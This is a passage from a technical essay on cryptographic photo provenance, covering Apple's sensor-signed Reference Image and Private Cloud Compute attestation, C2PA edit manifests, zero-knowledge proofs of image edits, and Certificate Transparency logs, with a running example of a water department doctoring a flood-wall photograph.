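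Google makes the Pixel phone, its security chip, operating system and camera app, and it also issues the certificate and supplies the offline timestamp for a Pixel picture. It also develops the photo app and the messaging app in which many people would check the picture. Apple's sensor design similarly depends on trust in Apple. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that the claim that the private key never leaves the sensor is Apple's own. An independent laboratory can test how well a chip resists thieves, as in the Titan M2's certification, but such a test gives little evidence about which keys the company chooses to certify.

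Makers are able to sign false pictures, but none of the documented failures shows a maker doing so deliberately. Outsiders extracted the keys of systems built by Canon and Nikon, Nikon overlooked a camera function, researchers broke Samsung's key protection, and Buchanan got false pictures signed on phones without the maker's involvement. Makers also have a commercial reason not to sign false pictures, since a single proven case would discredit every picture their cameras had signed.

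The argument that a state could compel a maker also rests on what the state is able to do. A government with legal power over a company could order it to certify a key or sign an update, and could perhaps forbid it to tell anyone. How likely this is depends on the country and the company, not on the cryptography. A city water department has no such power over Google or Sony. If its employee's phone signs the picture of the cracked wall, the department would have to defeat the protections of a company that has no interest in the wall, which is a real obstacle. A national government with a phone maker under its jurisdiction may only need to issue an order.

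Such a government may not need the order. Compelling a company involves lawyers and engineers, and someone may object or disclose the order. With a private exploit on a phone it already owns, the government can produce the same valid signature, and the maker can truthfully say that it certified a genuine phone.

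## Apple Reference Image: signing in the sensor

On a Pixel, a false picture can get a genuine signature because the operating system handles the image data before the chip signs it. On 15 September 2026, Apple published the design of Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max in which the main camera's sensor signs its own raw readings before the operating system handles them.

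In its post, Apple rejects two simpler designs. Signing only the sensor's raw values leaves people without a viewable picture, and signing after processing gives an attacker time to tamper with the data before it is signed. Instead, the phone makes a signed raw file, the "secure digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture, the reference image.

### The signatures on the negative

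Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the factory line, and Apple certifies the public key. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, describes this step in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, has a separate key. Apple signs a record that pairs this key with the sensor's, so that a server can later check that the sensor and the chip belong to the same phone.

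When the photographer selects the mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. It signs the pixels immediately after capture, and its firmware cannot change them. It skips all the usual processing.

Mohammad Husain and Viet Nguyen of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, express the two signatures as formulas in *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*. The sensor signs first:

σₛ = Sign(SKₛ, R ‖ h)

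Here SKₛ is the sensor's private key, R is the array of raw pixels, and h is a hash of the time token and the device records. The Secure Enclave then signs:

σₑ = Sign(SKₑ, H(σₛ) ‖ M)

SKₑ is the Secure Enclave's private key, and M is metadata that the sensor does not produce, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. Because σₑ covers a hash of σₛ, nobody can attach one photograph's metadata to another. A compromised operating system might still supply a wrong focal length, but it could not change the pixels without invalidating σₛ.

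Signing in the sensor closes the gap that Buchanan exploited on Android, because an attacker who controls an iPhone's operating system receives the pixels only after the sensor has signed them. Apple's design also protects the path between sensor and processor, which Jang set out to do.

### The two time bounds

The phone collects a token from Apple's timestamp service about every 15 minutes on average, and h contains the latest one. Because the sensor signs the token together with the pixels, the token sets a lower bound on the capture time, so the water department could not pass off last spring's photograph of the wall as new.

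The sensor's signature cannot cover the second timestamp, which does not exist until after the shot. A phone without a connection adds it later. According to the Swiss site macprime (Rechsteiner, 2026), if the server can't verify the lower token, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the lower bound because the feature did not exist before then. A picture with that default and a second timestamp from 20 October would have an interval of 203 days. Those bounds would be correct but nearly useless, so a viewer has to check the interval's length as well as its end date.

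### Development on Apple's servers

The negative is a DNG file, a common format for raw photographs. It can stay on the phone indefinitely. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers that Apple built for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company prefers end-to-end encryption for the most sensitive data in its cloud, which prevents the server from reading it. That is impossible here because a server has to read a photograph to develop it. PCC is meant to let a server read data without anyone at Apple being able to.

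The process runs as follows.

1. The phone asks the server for an attestation of its software, and checks that the software appears in a public log of approved releases. Only then does it release the key to the upload.
2. The phone sends the whole negative: the raw pixels, both signatures, the device records, the time tokens and the metadata.
3. The server checks the signatures and timestamps, confirms that sensor and Secure Enclave belong together, and confirms that the phone was running approved software.
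4. A neural network gives the raw data a confidence score, which estimates whether they have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors.
5. The server reconstructs the colours, adjusts the tones and compresses the result to a JPEG.
6. It hashes the JPEG, consults the revocation records and obtains a signature from Apple's signing service.

TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the final signature combines RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA-87 is designed to withstand quantum computers, and Apple wants people to be able to check these photos decades from now.

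The photographer gets both an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and the reference image. The Photos app displays them side by side, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). Viewing a reference image requires Apple's 2026 operating system for the iPhone, iPad or Mac, but Apple has promised support in other companies' viewers.

The finished picture does not include the sensor's signature. In the passages that Tsai quotes, Apple says it wanted to avoid a public credential for photographers and any public link between two pictures from the same sensor, so its own signing service signs every reference image instead. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but a viewer with just the JPEG can check only Apple's signature.

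### Revoking a picture or a sensor

Apple can revoke a single reference image or every image from one sensor, and TechSpot reports that it can do so without looking at the pictures. Gregory explains that if a series of photographs from one camera drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all.

Apple can be this selective, as Nikon could not in 2025, because it keeps information that the public doesn't have. According to Husain and Nguyen's summary of Apple's privacy notice, PCC passes sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple, but not the raw photograph.

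The scoring model is private. Gregory thinks the secrecy is defensible because publishing a fraud detector helps people evade it, and he describes the score as a probability, separate from the yes-or-no check of the signatures. But the secrecy leaves a photographer whose sensor Apple revokes with little basis for an appeal. A genuine picture that embarrasses a powerful institution could be discredited by a wrong score or by an order to Apple, and outsiders could not distinguish either case from real fraud.

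### When the publisher alters the photograph

Suppose the water department's employee photographs the cracked wall in this mode at 14:05. The colleague then paints out the crack and wants Apple's signature on the result. If the colleague alters the raw file, σₛ no longer matches R and the negative fails the server's check. If the colleague alters the JPEG after development, Apple's signature no longer verifies. The department doesn't control a key that could produce a valid new signature in either case.

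So the colleague edits the ordinary photograph, which Apple never signed, and the department publishes the edited version. A viewer's options then depend on what else the department releases.

If the department releases only the edited photograph, viewers have nothing to compare it with. The reference image may be in the employee's photo library with the crack in plain view, but the public can't know it exists. If the department also releases the reference image, the deception fails because anyone can compare the two pictures and see the crack. The comparison takes no forensic skill and doesn't rely on the department's list of edits, which is the weak point of a C2PA record. If the department hands over the undeveloped negative, which Rechsteiner says an owner can do, the recipient has the raw pixels and the sensor's own signature.

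A dishonest department would release only the edited photograph, but it also has two easier options earlier in the process. An employee can take the picture without using the optional mode, or the department can decline development. A missing reference image raises no suspicion while only two phone models can make one.

The design is more useful to someone with the power to demand the file. An insurer could make reference images a condition of paying for flood damage, and failure to produce one would then count against the department. A court could order the employee's phone preserved, but it would need to act quickly to save the negative, which holds the raw data. After development, the phone keeps the reference image but moves the negative to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

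### Photographing a screen

Gregory has worked on trusted capture tools for about fifteen years and helped write C2PA's guiding principles. He calls Apple's approach the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality, and praises how it separates trust from identity and responds to failures. He adds that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud analysis checks for recapture, as other capture apps already do.

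The confidence score probably won't detect a photograph of a screen, because its published purpose is to test whether data came from a genuine sensor, and the photograph's data did. The score might react to screen patterns if Apple trained the model on them, but Apple has not said so. Until it does, a viewer should assume that a department can display its doctored picture on a good monitor, photograph it in reference mode, and get a reference image of a sound wall with accurate time bounds.

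Apple is usually careful in its wording and promises a picture of what the sensor captured. But it also calls a reference image "a real photograph", and many people will take that phrase to mean more than Apple can guarantee.

### When Apple is the signer under suspicion

Apple certifies the sensors, supplies both time bounds, approves the server software, runs the scoring model and signs the result. There is no sign that it has abused these powers. The question is how much an outsider could check if it did.

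| Step | What an outsider can repeat | What rests on Apple's word |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor key | Checking σₛ, with the negative and the sensor's certificate | That the certified key exists only inside a sensor |
| Capture mode | Nothing from the file alone | That the firmware cannot change the pixels |
| Time bounds | Checking the signatures on the tokens | That the service gave the right time |
| Confidence score | Nothing | The model and the threshold |
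| Development | Inspecting the published server software | That the software did nothing else with the picture |
| Final signature | Verifying it | That the signing service signs only what PCC developed |
| Revocation | Seeing the result | The reason |

The final signature matters most, because it is the only one an ordinary viewer sees. If Apple's signing service signed a JPEG that no sensor had recorded, the viewer's software would report it as a valid reference image. An investigator could not prove the forgery from a missing negative, because negatives are deleted after 30 days by default.

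The photographer can limit this dependence a little by keeping the negative and having an independent authority timestamp its hash. This would give an upper bound on the capture time that does not come from Apple. The lower bound still depends on Apple, because the sensor signs only Apple's token.

As evidence about its servers, Apple publishes the software images that run on them and a research environment in which outsiders can run a slightly modified version. An independent audit has also examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up the servers. The audit is reassuring about how the service is run, but Apple commissioned it, and it does not test what the software does to a photograph.

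In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Husain and Nguyen accept that hardware from several makers may be harder for one party to compromise physically. Apple still decides which software the servers may run, so the change does not restrain Apple, and users must trust more companies.

### Which program ran, and what it did

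Before the phone uploads a negative, it applies a test that can be written like this. Let P be the server's program, H(P) the hash of it that the hardware reports, and L the log of approved releases:

accept P if the attestation of H(P) is valid and H(P) is in L

The test establishes which program is running, but not what the program does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this point about attestation in 2004, in a paper that Husain and Nguyen quote at length. Attestation certifies exact code, and people infer that the code behaves well because they trust its supplier.

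Somebody could close the gap by reading the program. In passages Tsai quotes, Apple says experts can examine the software to verify that PCC does not alter a negative. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that this is difficult. Apple provides no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't compile the published source code to confirm that it matches the program Apple ships. The shipped programs also lack symbols, the names that help a reader follow what each part does, so experts can study them only slowly. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple may also publish some releases up to 90 days late under specified circumstances.

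Outsiders examine this software and find flaws in it. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security firm Sentry in July 2026, announced that one of the firm's researchers had received $150,000 for reporting a flaw in PCC. The award is evidence of Apple's openness, but the flaw is a reason not to assume that the servers can't be compromised.

### The experiment with two servers

Husain and Nguyen asked whether attestation and a log could prove Apple's privacy claim that nobody, including Apple, can see the pictures. They built a small model of the system to show how far a program can misbehave and still pass the test.

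They ran two server programs on their own computers. Both accepted a photograph, resized it and returned a JPEG, but one also kept some data in the background. A third program simulated the phone, and accepted a server only if its attestation was valid and its program appeared in a signed log, which listed both server programs.

The researchers sent 27 public-domain photographs to each server. Both servers passed every check and returned JPEGs that were identical byte for byte. As a control, the researchers removed the data-keeping program from the log. The stand-in for the phone then rejected that program, which showed that the checks were running.

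What the second server kept was a gradient, the set of adjustments that one training step would make to a neural network. It looks like a by-product of machine learning, but for a simple network it can amount to a copy of the picture. Suppose a neuron computes z = w·x + b from a picture x, where w is a list of weights and b a single number. If δ is the rate at which the network's error changes with z, then the gradient for the weights is δx and the gradient for b is δ. Anyone who has both can divide:

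x = δx / δ

This works as long as δ isn't zero. The researchers shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the training step and recovered all 27 small pictures, with a maximum pixel error of 0.00000006. Each gradient was about 48 kilobytes. The extra work added 3 to 57 milliseconds to the processing of files from 1 to about 94 megabytes, which was under 7 per cent in every case but the smallest.

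A 64 by 64 thumbnail would show a face or a street but not a hairline crack. Storing enough data to recover the full picture took far more space, about 1.5 gigabytes for the largest file, which would be much harder to hide.

The experiment has considerable limits, most of which the paper states. The researchers used neither Apple's servers nor its research environment, and a software key stood in for the secure hardware. The programs received JPEGs, not signed raw files, and could write to local storage, whereas Apple requires PCC to process requests without keeping state. The log was fixed in advance, and the researchers had put the misbehaving program in it themselves. That program was bound to pass, because the test checks only that a program is in the log. The conclusion therefore follows from the rule alone, and the experiment adds only that the misbehavior requires few resources. Husain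 and Nguyen say explicitly that they do not claim Apple trains on these photographs.

To run a real version of their second server, Apple would also have to put the program in its log, where anyone could study it, and hope that nobody recognised the extra step. The log makes this riskier for Apple but not impossible.

Identifying a server program also doesn't establish whether it alters pictures, but alteration is easier to catch than secret data retention. A program that secretly keeps data can still return a perfect photograph, as the experiment showed, whereas one that removes a crack has to return a photograph without it, and anyone who kept the raw file can develop it by other means and compare. The best safeguard against alteration is therefore probably the raw file rather than the log, but Apple's software deletes the raw file unless the owner intervenes.

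### Ways to depend less on Apple

Husain and Nguyen go through several alternatives, mostly with privacy in mind. They look rather different when Apple is the suspected forger.

Developing the picture entirely on the phone would keep the raw data private, but Apple would still write the software and certify the keys. Letting users choose the cloud provider would move the trust somewhere else, as the paper concedes. An open developing program that always produced the same output from the same negative would help more, because any newspaper or court could run it and check whether the result matched Apple's picture. However, some corrections are specific to the hardware, and the confidence score would be hard to standardise. Having several independent developers process the negative and compare results would spread the power to sign, but each would see the photograph unless some further protection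 were used. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation followed a given rule without revealing its input, would avoid that exposure but still require a lot of computation for image processing.

All of these concern the step from the negative to the finished picture. None would help if Apple certified a key held outside any sensor, because an open developing program would turn a fabricated negative into a convincing photograph. Apple also keeps the factory record that pairs each key with a sensor, and only someone with independent access to the production line could check it.

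## Linking an edited picture to its signed original

Apple's servers turn a signed negative into a viewable picture, so Apple vouches for that step. Other signing cameras sign a finished file, and the picture departs from what was signed later, when somebody edits the file for publication. Once the colleague crops the flood-wall picture x₀, the new file x does not match d₀, the hash in the camera's manifest. Resizing the picture for a web page or recompressing it has the same effect.

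Here the water department, the party under suspicion, has to vouch that the edited picture x came from the signed original x₀ through harmless changes. There are three published ways to link the two. The editing program can describe its own edits, the publisher can release the signed original beside the edited picture, or the publisher can attach a mathematical proof about the edit.

### The editing program's account

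In C2PA's example, a newspaper's media desk crops a photojournalist's signed picture and darkens its edges. The editing program writes a new manifest recording that it opened an earlier file, cropped it and darkened the edges. The manifest lists the earlier file as an "ingredient" and marks it as the parent of the new one. The camera's manifest stays in the edited file, so after several rounds of editing the file contains a chain of manifests.

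The camera's signature on its claim still verifies, but a viewer without the original picture x₀ has nothing to compare with the digest d₀. The viewer relies on the editing program's record of the changes from x₀ to x.

C2PA allows that account to leave out detail. It recommends writing a manifest at significant moments, such as export, rather than for every edit. If no standard action fits, a program can report a generic edit with a free-text description, such as C2PA's example, "Paintbrush tool". A truthful record of painting out the crack might contain only that generic edit and description. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that each list of actions declare whether it is complete, but the program that writes the list also makes the declaration.

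Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* (2024) that a chain requires the reader to trust not only the camera but also every editing program and the safety of its signing key. Open-source editors typically have no way to protect a key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also notes that re-signing an edited picture presumes trust in the software. The objection is stronger when the department is the suspect, because the program runs on the department's own computers.

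### Replacing the whole record

An accurate chain doesn't help viewers if it never reaches them. C2PA's guidance advises against replacing a file's existing records with a new one, because that would completely change the file's provenance. But it allows exceptions, such as a publisher that prefers to delete the picture's whole capture and editing history and keep only its own publishing details.

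The passage appears in C2PA's guidance for versions 1.4 and 2.2. The guidance now on C2PA's specification site, which covers watermarking actions introduced in version 2.3, still contains it word for word.

C2PA therefore discourages dropping the earlier record (capability 4) but accepts it. If the colleague paints out the crack, the publishing system can discard the manifests from the camera and the editing program and write a new one. The new manifest must record that the software opened an existing file, but that file need not have any provenance. No check fails, and the viewer sees a valid signature with no history.

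C2PA describes a possible remedy called a manifest repository, which stores records outside the picture files and lets software search for them using a picture's visual fingerprint or watermark. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a man strips the record from a citizen journalist's old video of civil unrest, attaches his own, and offers the video as evidence of a recent event. A news producer searches a repository run by news organisations, finds the journalist's record with its earlier timestamp, and rejects the man's version.

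This could also expose the water department if somebody had deposited the camera's manifest before the department discarded it. But deposits are voluntary, and the department itself would have to make this one. C2PA recommends that creators keep the ability to redact or remove their deposits, which protects photographers but would also help a department that wanted to hide something.

### Redaction leaves a trace

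Publishers can have honest reasons to remove information. A photojournalist in a conflict zone, for example, may need to hide where she was standing. C2PA has a narrower tool for this, called redaction. Under version 2.3, a later signer can remove a single assertion from an earlier manifest, but the new claim must list the removal. The entry includes the assertion's label, so a viewer can tell that a thumbnail or the camera's metadata, for instance, is missing. The signer may not redact the list of actions or the hash that ties a manifest to its file.

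The earlier claim still contains the hash of the missing assertion, so anyone who later obtains the assertion can confirm that it is the one the camera signed. Software can mix random bytes into an assertion before hashing it, which makes the missing value harder to guess from the hash. A copy of the full record in a repository could still reveal the location, and C2PA warns creators of that risk.

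A publisher can also redact the reference to an ingredient. If nothing else refers to the ingredient's manifest, C2PA requires the software to delete that manifest. The camera's record then disappears, but the viewer can see that somebody removed an ingredient. This protects a photographer nearly as well as replacing the whole record, without making the picture look as if it never had one. The replacement passage therefore seems hard to justify, except where the mere existence of an earlier record would endanger someone.

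Redaction also helps the dishonest department a little, because the department may redact the camera's thumbnail, the only thing in the chain that would still show the crack. A careful viewer would notice the redaction and might ask why a picture of a wall needed it.

### Releasing the signed original

The department could instead publish x₀ beside x. The viewer's software hashes x₀, compares the result with d₀ and checks the camera's signature. The viewer can then compare the two pictures by eye, or apply the declared edit f to x₀ and test whether f(x₀) = x. Neither check depends on the editing program or its key.

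This is the simplest of the three approaches and in one respect the strongest, because the viewer sees everything the editor cut or changed. But it also exposes what an honest editor meant to protect. A newspaper that blurs a child's face can't publish the unblurred file, and the part cropped out of a picture may show a house number or an informant.

Redoing the edit also takes computation. *ZK-IMG* (2022), which presents a system for proofs about edits, reports that a viewer given the original can need more time to redo an edit than to check a proof of it. This hardly matters for a single photograph, since a reader can spot a missing crack by eye. The main difficulty, as with Apple's reference images, is that a department that had painted out the crack would not release x₀.

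### Proving the edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof keeps part of its input hidden from the checker. For an edited photograph, the division looks like this:

- public: the edited picture x, the edit f and the camera's public key J
- hidden: the original x₀ and the camera's signature s₀

The statement is that whoever made the proof knows an x₀ and an s₀ for which both of these hold:

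Verify(J, H(x₀), s₀) = yes, and f(x₀) = x

The department's software computes a proof π from the hidden and public values. The department publishes π with x, f, J and the camera's certificate. The reader's browser then checks that π is valid for these public values, that J belongs to a certified camera, and that f is an acceptable edit. Datta and her co-authors suggest using the Associated Press's published list of permitted edits for the last check.

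In practice, nobody can make a valid proof without an original and a signature that satisfy both conditions, so it doesn't matter which program the department used or who made the edit. Datta and colleagues treat the camera and its key as the only root of trust, and the editor "is not trusted in any way". This is the only one of the three approaches that neither relies on the department's account of the edit nor requires it to disclose the original.

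### A crop and an altered face

Suppose that a signing camera had taken the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, and that browsers demanded a proof with every edited version. To keep the numbers small, let the whole photograph be a row of six brightness values:

x₀ = (31, 64, 118, 121, 70, 29)

Her face occupies the third to fifth values, so cropping to it gives x = (118, 121, 70). The proof succeeds because the publisher has x₀ and the camera's signature, and the declared crop produces x.

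Now somebody paints a bright tear on the face, so the published picture is (118, 186, 70). The publisher can try to account for the edit in three ways.

| What the publisher submits | Did the camera sign the hidden original? | Does the declared edit produce the published picture? | Is the edit permitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain crop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| The tear, declared as a crop of the genuine original | Yes | No: the crop gives 121, not 186 | Yes | No valid proof |
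| The tear, declared as a crop of an original with the tear already in it | No | Yes | Yes | No valid proof |
| The tear, declared as a crop and a repainted value | Yes | Yes | No | Valid proof, rejected by the browser |

The failure in the last row can happen even if the mathematics is sound. A proof can show that an edit followed any given rule, including "add a tear", so the protection also depends on who writes the list of permitted edits and whether browsers enforce it.

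### From tiny pictures to full-size photographs

Naveh and Tromer applied this idea before C2PA existed, in their 2016 system PhotoProof. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, PhotoProof could prove crops, flips, transpositions, rotations and brightness changes. Their tests used pictures of about 128 by 128 pixels, and Datta and her co-authors judge the proving time too long for practical use.

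ZK-IMG, by Kang and colleagues, was about 100 times as fast and handled pictures at 720p (roughly 0.9 megapixels). Its slowest edit, a convolution (the type of calculation used for blurring), took 82 seconds to prove and 8.1 milliseconds to check. It ran on a laptop, but its largest pictures had about a thirtieth as many pixels as those from a Sony or Leica signing camera.

The obstacle to larger pictures was the hash. A proof has to show that the hidden original really hashes to the value the camera signed, and a 30-megapixel photograph contains about 90 megabytes. SHA-256 scrambles bits in ways that are very costly to express in a proof. VerITAS replaces it with a hash that consists mostly of multiplication and addition:

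H(v) = P(A·v mod q)

Here v lists the pixel values of one colour, A is a fixed grid of random-looking numbers with 128 rows, and q is a large prime number. P is Poseidon, a hash designed for such proofs, which shrinks the result from 4,096 bytes to 32. The hash is secure only if the entries of v are small, so the proof must also show that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255. Otherwise a forger might find a different set of numbers with the same hash.

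With this method, Datta and colleagues could prove edits to 30-megapixel pictures on a virtual machine with 131 gigabytes of memory. In one version, proving the hash took 24 minutes, but checking the proof took more than three minutes, which is too long for a newspaper reader. In another, proving the hash took 60 minutes and checking the proof took 0.22 seconds. Proving the edit added from 1.4 minutes for greyscale to 5.8 minutes for blurring a tenth of the picture, not counting setup. They put the cost of the 60-minute hash proof at $2.42 per picture, plus at most 9 cents for each edit.

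Later systems can run on an ordinary laptop. Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2024) also studied proofs about confidential originals, and divided each picture into tiles to save memory. Datta and her co-authors object that blurring or resizing tile by tile doesn't match what standard photo software does. VIMz (2025) builds its proof in small steps and keeps the intermediate pictures in a series of edits private. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) compares these approaches with its own by cropping half of a 33-megapixel picture on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory.

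| System | Time to make the proof | Peak memory | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerITAS | Ran out of memory above 4 megapixels | – | – |
| VIMz | About 1 hour 50 minutes | 9.4 GB | About 11 KB |
| TilesProof-MT, a tile-based system | About 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 128 KB |
| HyperVerITAS | 6.6 minutes | 27 GB | Megabytes |

Six and a half minutes is still a long wait on a busy picture desk, but a newsroom could run the proof in the background for its most important photographs. The HyperVerITAS prototype supports only cropping and greyscale conversion. Its design treats such edits as one type of calculation, so cropping a picture and then converting it to greyscale should need only one proof.

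Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy flaw in VerITAS. Converting a picture to greyscale involves rounding, and VerITAS publishes the rounding errors so the browser can check the result. The researchers warn that a reader may be able to combine those errors with the grey picture to closely reconstruct the original. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors hidden and proves only that they are small.

Cropping alone can be verified with less computation. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes signatures that survive a crop. It acknowledges that zero-knowledge proofs allow more kinds of edit, including scaling, compression and blurring, but criticises their size and verification time. That criticism now applies less to VIMz, whose proofs are very small and take under a second to check. Crop-tolerant signatures can't easily be extended to resizing, because resizing blends the old pixels and the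 camera doesn't know in advance what size a publisher will want.

The larger obstacle for VerITAS and HyperVerITAS is that the camera must sign the new kind of hash, computed from the pixel values, whereas C2PA recommends SHA-256 for its records. On the VerITAS test machine, the new hash took 4.24 seconds for a 30-megapixel picture, compared with 1.71 seconds for SHA-256. A camera maker could probably speed this up with dedicated hardware, but the water department can't add it to cameras it already owns. The published picture must also match the proof pixel for pixel, so a social network that recompresses it would break the link again.

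### Proving a location without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs can also preserve some of the information that redaction would otherwise remove. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replace a hidden assertion with a proof of a fact about it. The photojournalist could remove her exact position and still prove that it lay within, for example, 300 kilometres of a named city.

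The proof avoids computing the distance outright. It compares an intermediate quantity in the standard formula with a threshold set by the permitted radius R:

sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) ≤ sin²(R/2E)

φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ the differences in latitude and longitude, and E is the Earth's radius. Simple polynomials stand in for the sines and cosines. In 99 per cent of cases the resulting error was no more than 36 metres at the scale of a city and about 1.1 kilometres at the scale of a country. A laptop made a proof in 0.64 seconds on average and checked it in 0.22, and the proof took up 768 bytes.

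This works well if the person redacting is honest. The paper's formal definition requires a proof that some committed value satisfies the distance test, but not that this value is the one whose hash the camera signed. Awan and Collomosse rely on the hash left in the camera's claim to make that connection, but a reader who suspects the publisher would want it proved too. That would mean proving a hash, the step that made picture proofs so computationally demanding, although a location is far smaller than a photograph.

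### What a valid proof leaves open

Datta and her co-authors give the example of an editor who crops Alice out of a photograph of her and Bob, then claims that Bob was alone. The crop is permitted and the proof is valid. The water department could likewise crop the cracked end of the wall out of the photograph.

The reader does learn the size of the cut, because f is public. In one VerITAS test, the crop reduced a picture from 6,632 by 4,976 pixels to 2,048 by 1,365, about 8.5 per cent of the original. A browser could display that figure, but the proof hides the other 91.5 per cent. This protects the bystander, but it also means a reader can't check whether the crop is misleading unless the original is released.

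Resizing can also hide details. Shrinking the picture between those two sizes replaces about twelve original pixels with one, but the resizing method that VerITAS proves calculates each new pixel from only four. At least two thirds of the original pixels therefore have no effect on the result, and a hairline crack one pixel wide could break up or vanish without anyone intending it.

The proof does not cover the text around the picture. VerITAS aims to carry the camera's date and location through the edit unchanged, which would contradict some false captions, but not one that gave the right wall and day and falsely called the wall "fully repaired". A proof about one picture also does not reveal that the employee took thirty-nine others.

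Some proof systems also need a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can make valid proofs of false statements. The tested version of VerITAS needs such a setup, so the department must not be the one to run that setup. The fastest version of HyperVerITAS does not need one.

Finally, every proof relies on the camera's signature. VerITAS assumes that an attacker can neither extract the camera's key nor make the camera sign a picture that its optics did not capture. The failures at Canon, Nikon and Google show that neither assumption is safe. VerITAS also leaves photographs of screens out of scope. It suggests that software could look for an implausible focal length, but expects attackers and detectors to keep adapting to each other. If the hidden original is a signed forgery, even a perfect proof shows only that the published picture is a faithful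 crop of that forgery.

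## Public logs of signed records

Every proof about an edit still depends on a signature, and outsiders learn of a signature only when somebody shows it to them. A dishonest signer can therefore secretly sign two versions of a picture or backdate a signature. The companies that issue website certificates could also sign in secret for years, but browser makers now require them to publish what they sign. This is the closest working precedent for a signing authority that the public does not trust.

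### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates accepted by software worldwide. The security firm Fox-IT investigated a breach there for the Dutch interior ministry and DigiNotar, and Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the events in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion.

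On 28 August somebody publicly posted a rogue certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar had not revoked it, and attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran.

Investigators of the DigiNotar breach identified 531 rogue certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. A suspicious entry could hint at misuse, but the absence of one did not rule it out. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records. Nobody could reliably separate the genuine certificates from the rogue ones, so the industry's rules required DigiNotar to revoke them all.

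DigiNotar was a victim, but if it had signed the rogue certificates on purpose, outsiders would have had no better chance of finding out, because DigiNotar kept the only list of what it had signed. The water department's archive of its published pictures has the same weakness.

### How browsers made issuers publish

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the DigiNotar breach was the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Several independent organisations run the logs, including Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Issuing a certificate now works like this:

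1. The issuer sends the details of the planned certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the entry soon.
3. The issuer puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
4. The visitor's browser looks for the receipts and rejects a certificate that has too few.

The last step forces issuers to publish. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy, an issuer that skips the logs breaks no rule, but Chrome rejects its certificate, so no website would want it. In March 2023, this strictness led browsers to reject more than 150,000 certificates from a single week because of logging errors, according to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED* (2023).

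Certificate Transparency gives website owners a chance to find false certificates for their sites, but it does not stop issuers from signing them. Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, credits the system with exposing several untrustworthy issuers, which browsers then stopped accepting (agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021)).

### Proving what is in the log

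A log may have millions of entries, and most people who rely on it will never download them. They still need to know that a particular entry is in the log and that nobody has changed the older entries since they last looked. A data structure called a Merkle tree lets them check both without downloading the whole log. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that Merkle trees were first used mainly to prove that an entry is present, and that Crosby and Wallach extended them in 2009 to logs that only grow.

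For example, a log might have four entries, e₁ to e₄, where e₃ is the water department's manifest for the flood-wall picture. The log's software hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left.

```
               R₄
            /      \
         h₁₂        h₃₄
        /   \      /   \
      h₁    h₂    h₃    h₄
      |     |     |     |
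      e₁    e₂    e₃    e₄
```

Here h₃ = H(e₃), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄) and R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄). The top value, R₄, is the root, and altering any entry changes it. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For e₃ it consists of h₄ and h₁₂. A viewer who has the manifest computes h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root. The viewer doesn't need the other entries.

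A consistency proof shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose the log has grown to eight entries by Friday. The old tree is now the left half of the new one, so

R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

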